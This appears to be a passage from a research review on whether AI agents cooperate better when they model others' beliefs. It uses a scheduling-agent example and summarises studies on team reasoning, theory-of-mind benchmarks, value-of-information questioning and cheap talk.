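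The number of members making predictions also matters. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* (2017) simulated agents that compete for a resource and try to anticipate where it will be. A few predictors did well among many agents that simply moved towards the resource. When most of the agents were predictors, the better predictors got less of the resource, and even a little prediction made the swarm unlikely to settle. The success of one mind-modelling agent in a group is therefore weak evidence about a group in which everyone has such an agent, at least where members compete.

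*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of worry to AI development in general. It calls an approach solipsistic if it treats the world as a fixed source of data that doesn't react to the system. In the paper's opening example, three rival booking systems learn to make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. On a Friday night, the restaurants are fully booked but have empty tables, although each system has done its job perfectly.

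Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a better system would predict these reactions. First, there are no data on how people respond to a system that has never existed. Second, people may change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it. Third, the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too fast to model, so designers end up treating everyone else as fixed again. They add that even perfect predictions would not be enough, because people want to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

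This position paper argues for its thesis without proving it. Its point about missing data is strongest when a system is released and gets weaker as people's responses come in. Trivedi and colleagues also accept that competition can produce cooperation under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with identifiable partners, reputations, and enough time to correct mistakes. They think AI systems in large markets often lack these conditions. Ana's team has all of them, since the same six people meet every week and can tell the agent to stop listing meetings as 9:55. So the argument is more convincing for booking systems than for an assistant in a small team.

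### Asking what "we" should do

Some philosophers and economists think the regress comes from asking the wrong question. Ana asks what she should do given what Ben will do, and Ben asks the same about her. In team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, each instead asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions best for the group, and does their part.

The standard example is a game called Hi-Lo. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 2 points if they both go to room A, 1 if they both go to room B, and 0 otherwise. Nearly everyone says they should go to A, but ordinary game theory doesn't quite imply this. Ana should go to A if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ben will, and Ben's choice likewise depends on what he expects of her. If each expected the other to go to B, both would be right to go there. A team reasoner goes to A because both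 going there is the best combination, without predicting what anyone else will do.

Suppose that in the email game, Ana and Ben, with their automatic confirmations, also look for the pair of rules that would be best for the two of them together. Ana should go whenever the client is in town, and Ben should go whenever he has received her first message. On mornings when the client is in town, they both go 90 per cent of the time and gain 2 between them, and Ana goes alone 10 per cent of the time and loses 2. That averages 1.6, compared with 0 if they stay. If Ana waited for a confirmation before going, the average would drop to 1.44. The plan therefore requires her to go even when no confirmation comes, although her own expected gain from going is then about −0.58.

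It is hard to tell whether people think like this, because shallow reasoning leads to the same choice in Hi-Lo. Someone who assumes that their partner will pick a room at random should also go to A. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2010) designed coordination games in which the two explanations predict different choices. One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported shallow reasoning about the partner. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

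Team reasoning still requires some beliefs about others. If Ben isn't thinking as a member of the team, Ana may go to see the client alone. Bacharach allowed for this by having members choose the plan that is best given the chance that some of them won't follow it. Members have to estimate that chance, but a single probability is much easier to manage than 125 chains.

Team reasoning has a larger gap when several combinations of choices are equally good. In Mu and colleagues' A/B game, two team reasoners would both conclude that they should make different choices from each other, but neither would know which of them should take A. Similarly, the two drivers can both see that they should pass on opposite sides of the road, but they need something else, such as a rule to keep left, to know which side each should take.

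## Do agents that model beliefs better cooperate better?

A scheduling agent could avoid every problem of mutual modelling and still work poorly with others. Researchers have run quite a few experiments, mostly with language models, to test whether agents cooperate better when they are better at inferring what others believe.

Suppose a designer improves the scheduling agent's theory of mind and Ana's team works no better. The agent may still be inferring the wrong beliefs, for example that Ana wants coffee when she has mistaken the room. It may correctly infer that Ana expects the meeting in room A but never message her. Or her belief may not affect the result. If a screen outside each room lists its meetings, Ana will notice her mistake at the door whatever the agent infers. Further work on inference would help only in the first case.

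### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, introduced the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind after an odd result in rock, paper, scissors. Language models played 100 rounds against a partner that always made the same move. When that move was rock, the models soon predicted it nearly every time, but they kept choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often, although paper would have won every round.

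The paper measures literal theory of mind by how far an agent's predictions are from what the partner does. It measures functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not giving the best possible response to this particular partner:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over all rounds t

Here rₜ is what the agent earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best response earns 1 per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

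Riemer and colleagues then compared each model's actual regret with the regret it would have had by simply playing the best reply to its own predictions:

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program with a table of past results | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
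| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner about as well as the simple program did, and played hardly better than at random.

The equilibrium strategy in this game is to choose each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense when every player is a perfect reasoner. But people aren't perfect reasoners, so an agent that always plays the equilibrium strategy with them gives up rewards it could have had.

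Perhaps the models failed to use a prediction from one step when making a choice in another. To test this, the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, its partner's next move. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habit. Telling the model to maximise its reward lowered its regret to 0.15. In a game like the restaurant problem where each diner prefers a different place, the model's regret was 1.34 per round when it knew the partner's move, compared with 0.21 for the program. A wrong inference about the partner's move can't explain these results, because the model was told the move.

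This is good evidence that a model can make the right prediction and not use it, but it comes from models that are now old. The DeepSeek model in the last row of the table, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly while predicting its partner badly. It was less reliable with partners that responded to the model's last move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with such a partner, its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the program.

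The partner that always plays rock has no beliefs to model, so an agent can adapt to it by recording its habits. Riemer and colleagues count this as functional theory of mind, because their definition requires only that an agent adapt well, by whatever method. Functional theory of mind therefore helps by definition, and the disputed question is whether representing beliefs is a good way to achieve it.

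### Household tasks that depend on who knows what

The tasks in *EnactToM* are closer to that question, because agents can complete them only if certain facts reach the partner who needs them. The 300 tasks are set in a simulated house, and nearly all are for two or three agents. Each agent has private information, is barred from some rooms, and can send only a few messages. In half the tasks, agents also have private goals.

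An AI coding agent wrote the tasks. To check each one, the researchers had a planning program find a solution and a team of agents complete the task in a trial where everyone received all the secrets. Without the trial, about half of the tasks would have been physically impossible. Agents that fail the real version should therefore be failing because of how they handle information, not because they can't do physical steps such as finding an object.

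The picture-frame task described earlier shows how a run can go wrong. The agent that knew the right cabinet spent the first 15 turns on other jobs. Another agent guessed a cabinet and sent the third agent there with the frame. By the time the first agent named the right cabinet, its partners had no messages left and the run was almost over.

Seven models attempted each task three times. After each run, the agents answered questions about one another's knowledge, such as what state another agent thought the fridge was in. On the hard half of the test, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models answered 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly.

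That comparison exaggerates the gap, because 45 per cent is an average over single runs. The models completed about 5 per cent of hard tasks in a single run. At that rate, three successes in a row would be extremely rare even if the models were equally likely to succeed on every task. The fair comparison is between 5 per cent and 45 per cent, which is still a large difference.

The hard tasks were also bred from failures. The coding agent worked from examples, and for the hard tasks, 90 per cent of the examples were ones that current models had failed to complete. For the standard tasks the share was 80 per cent. This selected for tasks that models fail to carry out, but not for belief questions that they get wrong, so part of the gap comes from how the researchers made the test. The standard tasks give a different picture:

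| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
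| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks, the average gap disappears, and both Gemini models scored higher on the tasks than on the belief questions. The models answered more than twice as many belief questions correctly on the hard tasks as on the standard ones, so the questions for the hard tasks seem to have been easier. The percentage of questions answered correctly is therefore not directly comparable to the percentage of tasks completed.

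In these figures, the models that answered more belief questions correctly also tended to complete more of the standard tasks, with a correlation of about 0.6 across all seven. On the hard tasks, the correlation was only about 0.25. Seven models are too few to establish much, and three of them (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2) had missing runs that counted as failures, which may have inflated the first correlation. The reported error margins are consistent with about 40 scored tasks in each half, fewer than the 150 available. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

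The researchers read 40 failed runs and judged that 37 had failed because of problems with who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge and never told the partner who needed to know. In another, the only agent that knew the right table could message just one partner. It first tried to message a different partner, then sent the one it could reach a less important fact. A third agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl down in a kitchen the partner wasn't allowed to enter.

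The agent with the fridge may have wrongly assumed that its partner already knew, or may never have considered whether its partner knew. The transcripts show only what the agents did, so we can't tell whether all of these were cases of agents having right beliefs and not using them.

Relaxing a rule that kept advice on how to coordinate out of the private information raised the success rate from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent, because agents followed the advice without having to work out what their partners knew. Teams of AI programmers likewise did better with a named safety lead than with general instructions to be responsible.

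### How often the beliefs are wrong

Models have become much better at written questions about who knows what, but they still make mistakes that would matter in Ana's office. FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses conversations that people leave and rejoin, so that some of them miss things. The model then answers questions in several formats about what each person knows. The strictest score counts a conversation only if the model gets every format right, since someone who had kept track of what each person knew would do so. On that score, people got 87.5 per cent and GPT-4, the best model in 2023, got 12.3 per cent.

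A later rerun on a fifth of the test found that four newer models all scored above 60 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored highest at 67.4 per cent. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the rerun used an AI grader in place of the original scoring. The models did well when a question offered two possible beliefs, but worse when they had to list everyone who knew a piece of information. People did about equally well on both kinds of question.

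In one conversation, Nathaniel arrived after someone had described volunteering in Ecuador, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that he knew about it. A scheduling agent that made this mistake would assume that a colleague who joined a call late had heard about the change of room. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake when it left a man off a list of people who knew something, apparently because he had heard it but hadn't said so.

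Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. When Nina comes in, Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. One model answered that Collin thinks Nina does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Both answers fit the conversation, and the model's seems better. When the evidence doesn't settle what someone believes, that belief makes a poor test question, even if the answer is chosen carefully.

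Models also seem worse at judging what a partner knows than at understanding their environment. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test based on real failures in teams of language models, cites results in which models scored above 80 per cent on questions about the environment but below 40 per cent on questions about what a partner knew. It also warns against blaming every failure between agents on poor theory of mind, since some come from badly designed protocols or misused tools.

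Acting on beliefs about others may be getting easier for models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model has to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. It controls what each character sees by sending them to different rooms, so it can't succeed without anticipating what each one will conclude. Acting was generally harder than answering questions, as in *EnactToM*, but the results suggest that this may no longer be true of recent models.

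### Improving theory of mind on purpose

Comparisons between models can't isolate theory of mind, because a model that is better at it is usually better at other things too. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried to improve this ability alone in GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They told the models to think ahead about how a conversation might develop, told them to take the other person's perspective, trained them on worked examples and, for Llama only, used reinforcement learning. These methods improved both models' scores on existing written tests.

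The researchers then had the models help simulated users with programming, document editing, and questions about maths, physics and morality. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on these goal-oriented tasks. On the questions, for example, GPT-4o scored 83.2 per cent before and between 82.6 and 83.4 per cent afterwards. Llama scored 71.4 per cent before and somewhat less with every method.

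The results were better in conversations meant to give emotional support. With the best method in each case, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. These gains were small but statistically significant. Llama gained less, and both training methods lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

Finally, 100 people each chose a subject that mattered to them, such as pressure at university or trouble at work, and ranked anonymous replies from the different versions over three rounds. The unmodified GPT-4o had an average rank of 2.53 out of four and the best modified version 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce. For Llama, the rankings were even closer to chance. So the improvement in the ratings was too small for people to notice reliably.

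The improved models did no better partly because the answer to a physics question is the same whatever the student believes. Modeling those beliefs can help only with explaining the answer or clearing up a misunderstanding. This is a weaker explanation for the same result in document editing, where the outcome depends on what the user wants. There, the methods may have taught the models to answer test questions without improving their understanding of a real user. Both models are well behind current ones, and no real people took part in the goal-oriented tasks.

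*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found that prompting models to use theory of mind improved group outcomes in games where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. On a scale from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the equilibrium among self-interested players, the prompt moved outcomes 0.035 towards 0. Asking models to reason step by step had no clear effect. The choice of game could make about 15 times as much difference as the theory-of-mind prompt, which suggests that a designer would often gain more by changing the rules that agents work under than by improving their theory of mind.

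*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of different kinds of information about a partner in teams of agents that act in a physical setting. The agents coordinated better when they shared context, especially a structured description of the partner's state. Having them explicitly anticipate the partner didn't reliably improve coordination further. The descriptions deliberately left out the partner's internal state, and the researchers never asked the agents about beliefs, so the study doesn't show that a model of beliefs would be useless. It does suggest giving agents a shared status board before asking them to predict one another.

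### Trials with people

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked with copies of themselves. The agents became fast, but their routines depended on a partner trained in the same ones, and they did much worse with people. Agents that trained with a model of human play did better with people, although that model copied recorded moves and didn't represent beliefs.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. An agent's hints can take on meanings that a partner who learned separately doesn't understand. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues found another remedy for Overcooked by training an agent with a varied collection of artificial partners. The agent worked well with people although its training included no human play. In these games, agents got better at working with people by depending less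 on a partner's exact habits, and they didn't need an explicit theory of mind.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an agent an explicit theory of mind and tested it with people. They built a kitchen game based on Overcooked, in which one person and one agent running on GPT-4o mini make burgers to order. One version of the agent had an extra module that regularly reviewed the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, for example that they dealt with urgent orders first. The agent used this description to decide what to do. The analysis covered 68 people, who each played three games with each version without knowing which was which.

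The module made no significant difference to the teams' scores. When nobody could send messages, the best scores averaged 180.8 with the module and 177.2 without. When only the person could send messages, the averages were 168.5 with it and 175.6 without. But people felt that the version with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The module seemed to help when the partner followed fixed rules. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. But each version played only ten games, and the scores varied so much between games that the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the difference as proof that the module works.

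If the module does help with a fixed partner, the result with people is less surprising, because people adapt too and may have made up for whatever the simpler agent failed to anticipate. Two partners who adjust at the same time can also interfere with each other, as agents that reasoned to the same depth did. The simpler agent could still learn about its partner by reviewing the history of the game and revising its own guidelines. Both players could also see the kitchen, so little was hidden apart from the person's plans. We can therefore learn little from the trial about someone in Ana's position, who may have a false belief that her partner could correct.

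The US defence agency DARPA had a similar problem in its ASIST programme, which built AI coaches with abilities like theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that participants could excel at the tasks without much social interaction. The coaches still made valuable contributions, but they had little need for theory of mind.

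Gurney concludes that researchers have studied how machines should model minds but neglected when they should. He proposes a theoretical model of conflict between two agents, in which theory of mind can help only if the agents have different information, because otherwise there is nothing to learn by modeling the other's mind. Complexity also matters. Gurney cites simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning about what others think one thinks helped in unpredictable negotiations but not in simpler ones. By this standard, a scheduling agent should model Ana's beliefs when she may have missed a notice, but not when the whole team has just heard an announcement.

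The strongest sign that theory of mind helps people and AI work together concerns the human's theory of mind. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral questions, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People got 55.5 per cent right alone. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, although Llama alone got only 39 per cent right.

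To measure theory of mind, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and could do. These ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings of 120 conversations. People with higher scores did better with AI, but not clearly better alone. People also got better replies on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than was usual for them, so a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

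The relationship is weak, though. The estimated difference between working with AI and working alone was 0.65, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 1.26, which only just excludes zero. The scores correlated at 0.22 with the part of people's skill at working with AI that was unrelated to how well they did alone. The study was also observational, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clear, specific message may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about the AI's knowledge.

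Gong and colleagues used questions from the same collection and the same two models, yet found no benefit from improving the AI's theory of mind. The two results are compatible because the person in these conversations decides what to ask and whether to trust the answer, whereas the AI only has to respond. Both of the person's decisions depend on what information the AI has. Riedl and Weidmann suspect that people currently do most of the adapting and that the models don't yet adapt to them. A scheduling agent has to decide whether to interrupt Ana, so it may have more use for a model of her than a homework assistant has for a model of a student.

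### Telling the explanations apart

The best evidence that agents can hold correct beliefs without using them is that Llama 3 played poorly even when it knew its partner's next move. *EnactToM* gives weaker support than its headline suggests, because the models got more than half of the belief questions on the hard tasks wrong, so wrong beliefs could account for many of the failures. The researchers also asked these questions at the end of a run, when an agent may have known things that it didn't know when it had to act. The explanation that the beliefs were irrelevant fits ASIST and the physics questions well, and probably fits part of the kitchen trial.

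A better experiment would first establish how much a partner's belief matters to the task. Researchers could adapt a measure from Riemer and colleagues, who calculate how much reward an agent loses on average if it prepares the best response to one partner and then meets a randomly chosen partner. In rock, paper, scissors with partners that never change their move, the average loss is 1 point per round, the same as for random play.

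For Ana, the corresponding loss comes from treating her as if she had a different belief. In the earlier example, a message gains 1 if she is mistaken about the room and loses 0.1 if she isn't. Suppose she is mistaken half the time and the agent guesses at random whether she is. On a quarter of mornings, she is mistaken but the agent doesn't message her, so it misses a gain of 1. On another quarter, it sends a useless message and loses 0.1. Its average loss is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.275 per morning. If messages annoyed nobody, the agent could send one every morning and lose nothing by ignoring what she believes, so the task couldn't be used to test whether theory of mind is useful.

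On tasks where beliefs matter, experimenters could give one agent an accurate report of what its partners believe at the moment it has to act, without telling the partners anything new. The trial runs in *EnactToM* instead gave every secret to everyone, which removed the differences in knowledge that the agents were supposed to handle. In another set of runs, the experimenters would also tell the agent which action those beliefs call for. Suppose the agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time unaided, 30 per cent with the report and 80 per cent with both. Then wrong or missing beliefs account for roughly 25 points of the shortfall, failure to use beliefs accounts for 50, and the last 20 have some other cause, such as clumsy execution.

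Giving an agent false reports would help test whether it uses the reports it receives. An agent that behaves the same whether a report is true or false isn't using it, even if it answers questions about the report well afterwards.

The experimenters can write the reports themselves when the partners are artificial, because they control what each partner has seen. But they would have to find out what Ana and her colleagues each believe, most obviously by asking them.

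## Can an agent ask instead of infer?

The scheduling agent could ask Ana where she thinks the meeting is. An honest answer would settle the question, while watching her walk to room A hundreds of times might not. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge one another's minds, suggests that the most widely effective way to understand another person's perspective accurately is to get it from them instead of inferring it.

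### Imagining a view and hearing it

Eyal, Steffel and Epley provide the main evidence in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described several tests of how well people understand others to 336 people online, about 68 per cent of whom expected participants to do better if they tried to put themselves in the other person's shoes.

The researchers then ran 25 experiments. Fifteen used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face or spotting fake smiles and lies. In most of the others, people predicted what a partner or a stranger would think of films, jokes, art or opinions. In each experiment, the researchers told a randomly chosen group to take the other person's perspective. Across all 25, this instruction slightly lowered accuracy, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

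The last experiment also tested asking. In each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| Strategy | Average error (scale points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
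|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they thought best | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Compared with the first group, asking about every statement reduced the error by 1.85 standard deviations, and imagining increased it by 0.68. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the researchers had picked statements for which a person's answer to one didn't help predict their answer to another. Confidence barely differed between the groups, so people didn't seem to notice how much asking had helped.

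The first group was also guessing what their partners thought, so the experiments show that deliberately trying to imagine someone's view adds nothing to ordinary guessing, but they don't show that ordinary guessing is useless. One exception was a false-belief puzzle in four of the experiments, where the instruction tended to make people less likely to assume that a character knew what they themselves knew. Eyal and colleagues left this puzzle out of the average because reducing that bias improves the score automatically. But the bias matters for the scheduling agent, which could wrongly assume that Ana knows what it knows.

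### When a question is worth the interruption

A question takes up someone's time, so the agent needs to know when the answer is worth it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after hearing the answer − expected value of the best action now

The agent should ask if this is more than the cost of asking.

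In the earlier calculation, Ana was on the phone to a client and the agent put the chance that she was mistaken about the room at 0.21. Messaging her had an expected value of about −0.11, so the agent did nothing, which was worth 0. If it knew whether she was mistaken, it would message her only when she was, which gains 1, so the answer is worth 0.21 × 1 = 0.21.

Asking Ana whether she knows the meeting is in room B can't do better than sending her a message, because the question would also interrupt her call and tell her the room. But if Ben is free and knows Ana's plans, the penalty for asking him might be only 0.05, which leaves a net gain of 0.16.

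Asking the person concerned makes more sense when a mistake would be serious. Suppose that moving the meeting to room A would benefit the team by 1, unless Ben needs the screen in room B, in which case the team would lose 3. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he does. Moving without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the agent would leave the meeting where it is. If it asks, it can move the meeting only when Ben doesn't need the screen, which has an expected value of 0.7. The table gives this case and two others.

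| Chance that Ben needs the screen | Loss if he does | Best choice without asking | Expected value with his answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | Stay, worth 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 3 | Move, worth 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 30 | Move, worth 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

If the penalty for interrupting Ben is 0.1, the agent should ask in the first and third cases. A simpler agent that asks whenever it is less than 95 per cent sure would fail to ask in the third case, because it ignores how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with such thresholds in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

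The agent may not need to ask if people can easily undo what it does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that acting first was often better when users could easily correct an answer. The scheduling agent could propose room A and let Ben reject it with one click. In a separate test on household tasks, which did not allow such corrections, the paper's assistant satisfied about half of a simulated user's unstated preferences. It did nearly as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

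The value of asking also depends on when the agent asks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a set point during the task. On one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, agents given three attempts succeeded at least once 78 per cent of the time if the missing information arrived a tenth of the way through. The success rate fell to 50 per cent at three tenths and 39 per cent at seven tenths, no better than the 40 per cent without the information. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway. When the models chose for themselves whether and when to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash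 never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

If several agents share one person's attention, each question also delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove that no ranking of questions that considers each agent separately is optimal. They also show that an agent with other work can benefit from asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. An agent that needs Ben's answer for Thursday should therefore ask on Monday and work on the agenda in the meantime.

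### Better questions, and what they do to people

Models can learn to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid some of the details in image descriptions and rewarded an assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. People who used the trained assistant got images significantly closer to the ones they were trying to reproduce, with fewer questions and in less time.

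How often an agent asks questions does not determine how well it asks them. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked questions at similar rates when a request was vague differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed. For programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small trained model that matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The small model favoured questions that mattered to the task and that the user could answer.

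Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half first answered two clarifying questions. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as installation within a week. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

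Their recommendations also matched the preferences they had just given, so the better fit may explain some of this. Either way, after the agent has asked Ben about the screen, he may check a booking less closely and miss that it is for the wrong day.

An assistant can also try to predict a person's reply instead of asking them a question. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to write a draft, predict what the user would say about it, and revise the draft if the predicted reply was unfavourable. The user sees only the final version. During training, a simulated user replied to every draft, including the hidden ones, and the model learned from the difference between those replies and its predictions.

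The model solved 79.6 per cent of a set of maths problems and passed 51.1 per cent of coding tests, compared with 74.1 and 48.9 per cent for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. A version that drafted and revised in the same way, but wasn't trained to predict replies, scored 77.8 and 47.0 per cent. So learning to predict the user accounts for only about a third of the gain in maths, and the margins of error are large enough that even this could be due to chance. The overall evidence is stronger, because training on predictions raised the score in all six comparisons.

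The trained model almost stopped asking questions in maths and coding, where the request contained most of the information it needed. In writing tasks, where much of that information was missing, about a third of the model's moves were questions. When Zeng and colleagues pushed the model to ask more, its scores fell in all three areas. But they warn that when only the user has the missing information, a predicted reply is a guess, so the model should ask. Another language model simulated all the users in the study. Real people may be harder to predict, as the poor results of many digital twins suggest.

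### Why an answer can mislead

Ana has no reason to lie about where she thinks the meeting is, but people do have reasons to misreport other things. Economists have worked out how much an answer can convey when the person giving it has such a reason. They call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and nobody can check whether it is true.

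Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk in 1982. Suppose the agent asks Ben how long his agenda item needs, and the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The agent wants to give him exactly that long, but Ben always wants six minutes more. If the agent took him at his word, he would add six minutes. If it learned to subtract six, he would add twelve, so the agent can't believe any exact figure he gives.

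A vaguer answer can be trustworthy. Suppose "short" means under 18 minutes and "long" means 18 or more. The agent gives Ben the average time for his answer, 9 minutes for "short" and 39 for "long". If his item needs exactly 18 minutes, he would like 24, so he is equally happy with 9 or 39 because both are 15 minutes off. He prefers 9 minutes for a shorter item and 39 for a longer one, so he has no reason to lie. But if Ben always wanted at least 15 extra minutes, the agent could learn nothing from his answer and would have to give him 30 minutes whatever he said.

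This analysis covers a single exchange. An agent that sees how long Ben talks each week can learn that he exaggerates, and it could record his estimate as a public commitment. Cheap talk is therefore less of a problem in a regular team than among strangers, and least of one when people want the same outcome.

People also misreport their preferences to avoid disapproval, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Suppose five of the six team members want to drop the weekly meeting. Two of them will say so only after one colleague has, and the other three only after two, three and four colleagues have, respectively. If the agent asks in the team chat, nobody will object, and it will wrongly infer that everyone wants to keep the meeting. If one of the first two were slightly bolder and spoke first, all five would soon object. Kuran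 used this kind of model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

Asking people privately helps, as it did with the husbands in Riyadh. It works less well in a small team, because the totals can show how individuals answered. If the agent reports that all six members want to drop the meeting, it has revealed everyone's answer. People may also give the agent the answer they would give their manager if they think the manager can read the replies.

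Sometimes people have no view until someone asks for it. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of people gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose between two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. They also said how much each bet was worth to them. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other, so the bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the researchers asked.

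If Ana has never thought about afternoon meetings, her answer may likewise depend on how the agent words the question. Her preference would then be closer to indeterminate than hidden, at least until she answers. Some partners in the couples study may also have formed an opinion during the five-minute conversation and then repeated it on the questionnaire, which would make asking look more accurate than it is.

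### Knowing what to ask

If Ana has the wrong room in mind, she will sincerely answer yes to "Do you know where the meeting is?" The agent has to ask which room she is going to, and it will only ask that if it suspects she has the wrong one. It can't ask everyone about everything, because questions take time and extra messages can disrupt the work. The couples needed five minutes to get through 20 statements, and in the kitchen trial by Zhang and colleagues, two-way communication lowered team performance.

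The methods for choosing questions therefore contain partner models too. To calculate what a question is worth, Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely the user is to give each possible answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulate both the user's answers and the user's corrections. Asking still requires theory of mind, but it makes its mistakes less serious, because the agent only needs to suspect that Ben might want the screen. The assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also performed reasonably well when its model of the user was inaccurate.

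### Partners that are software

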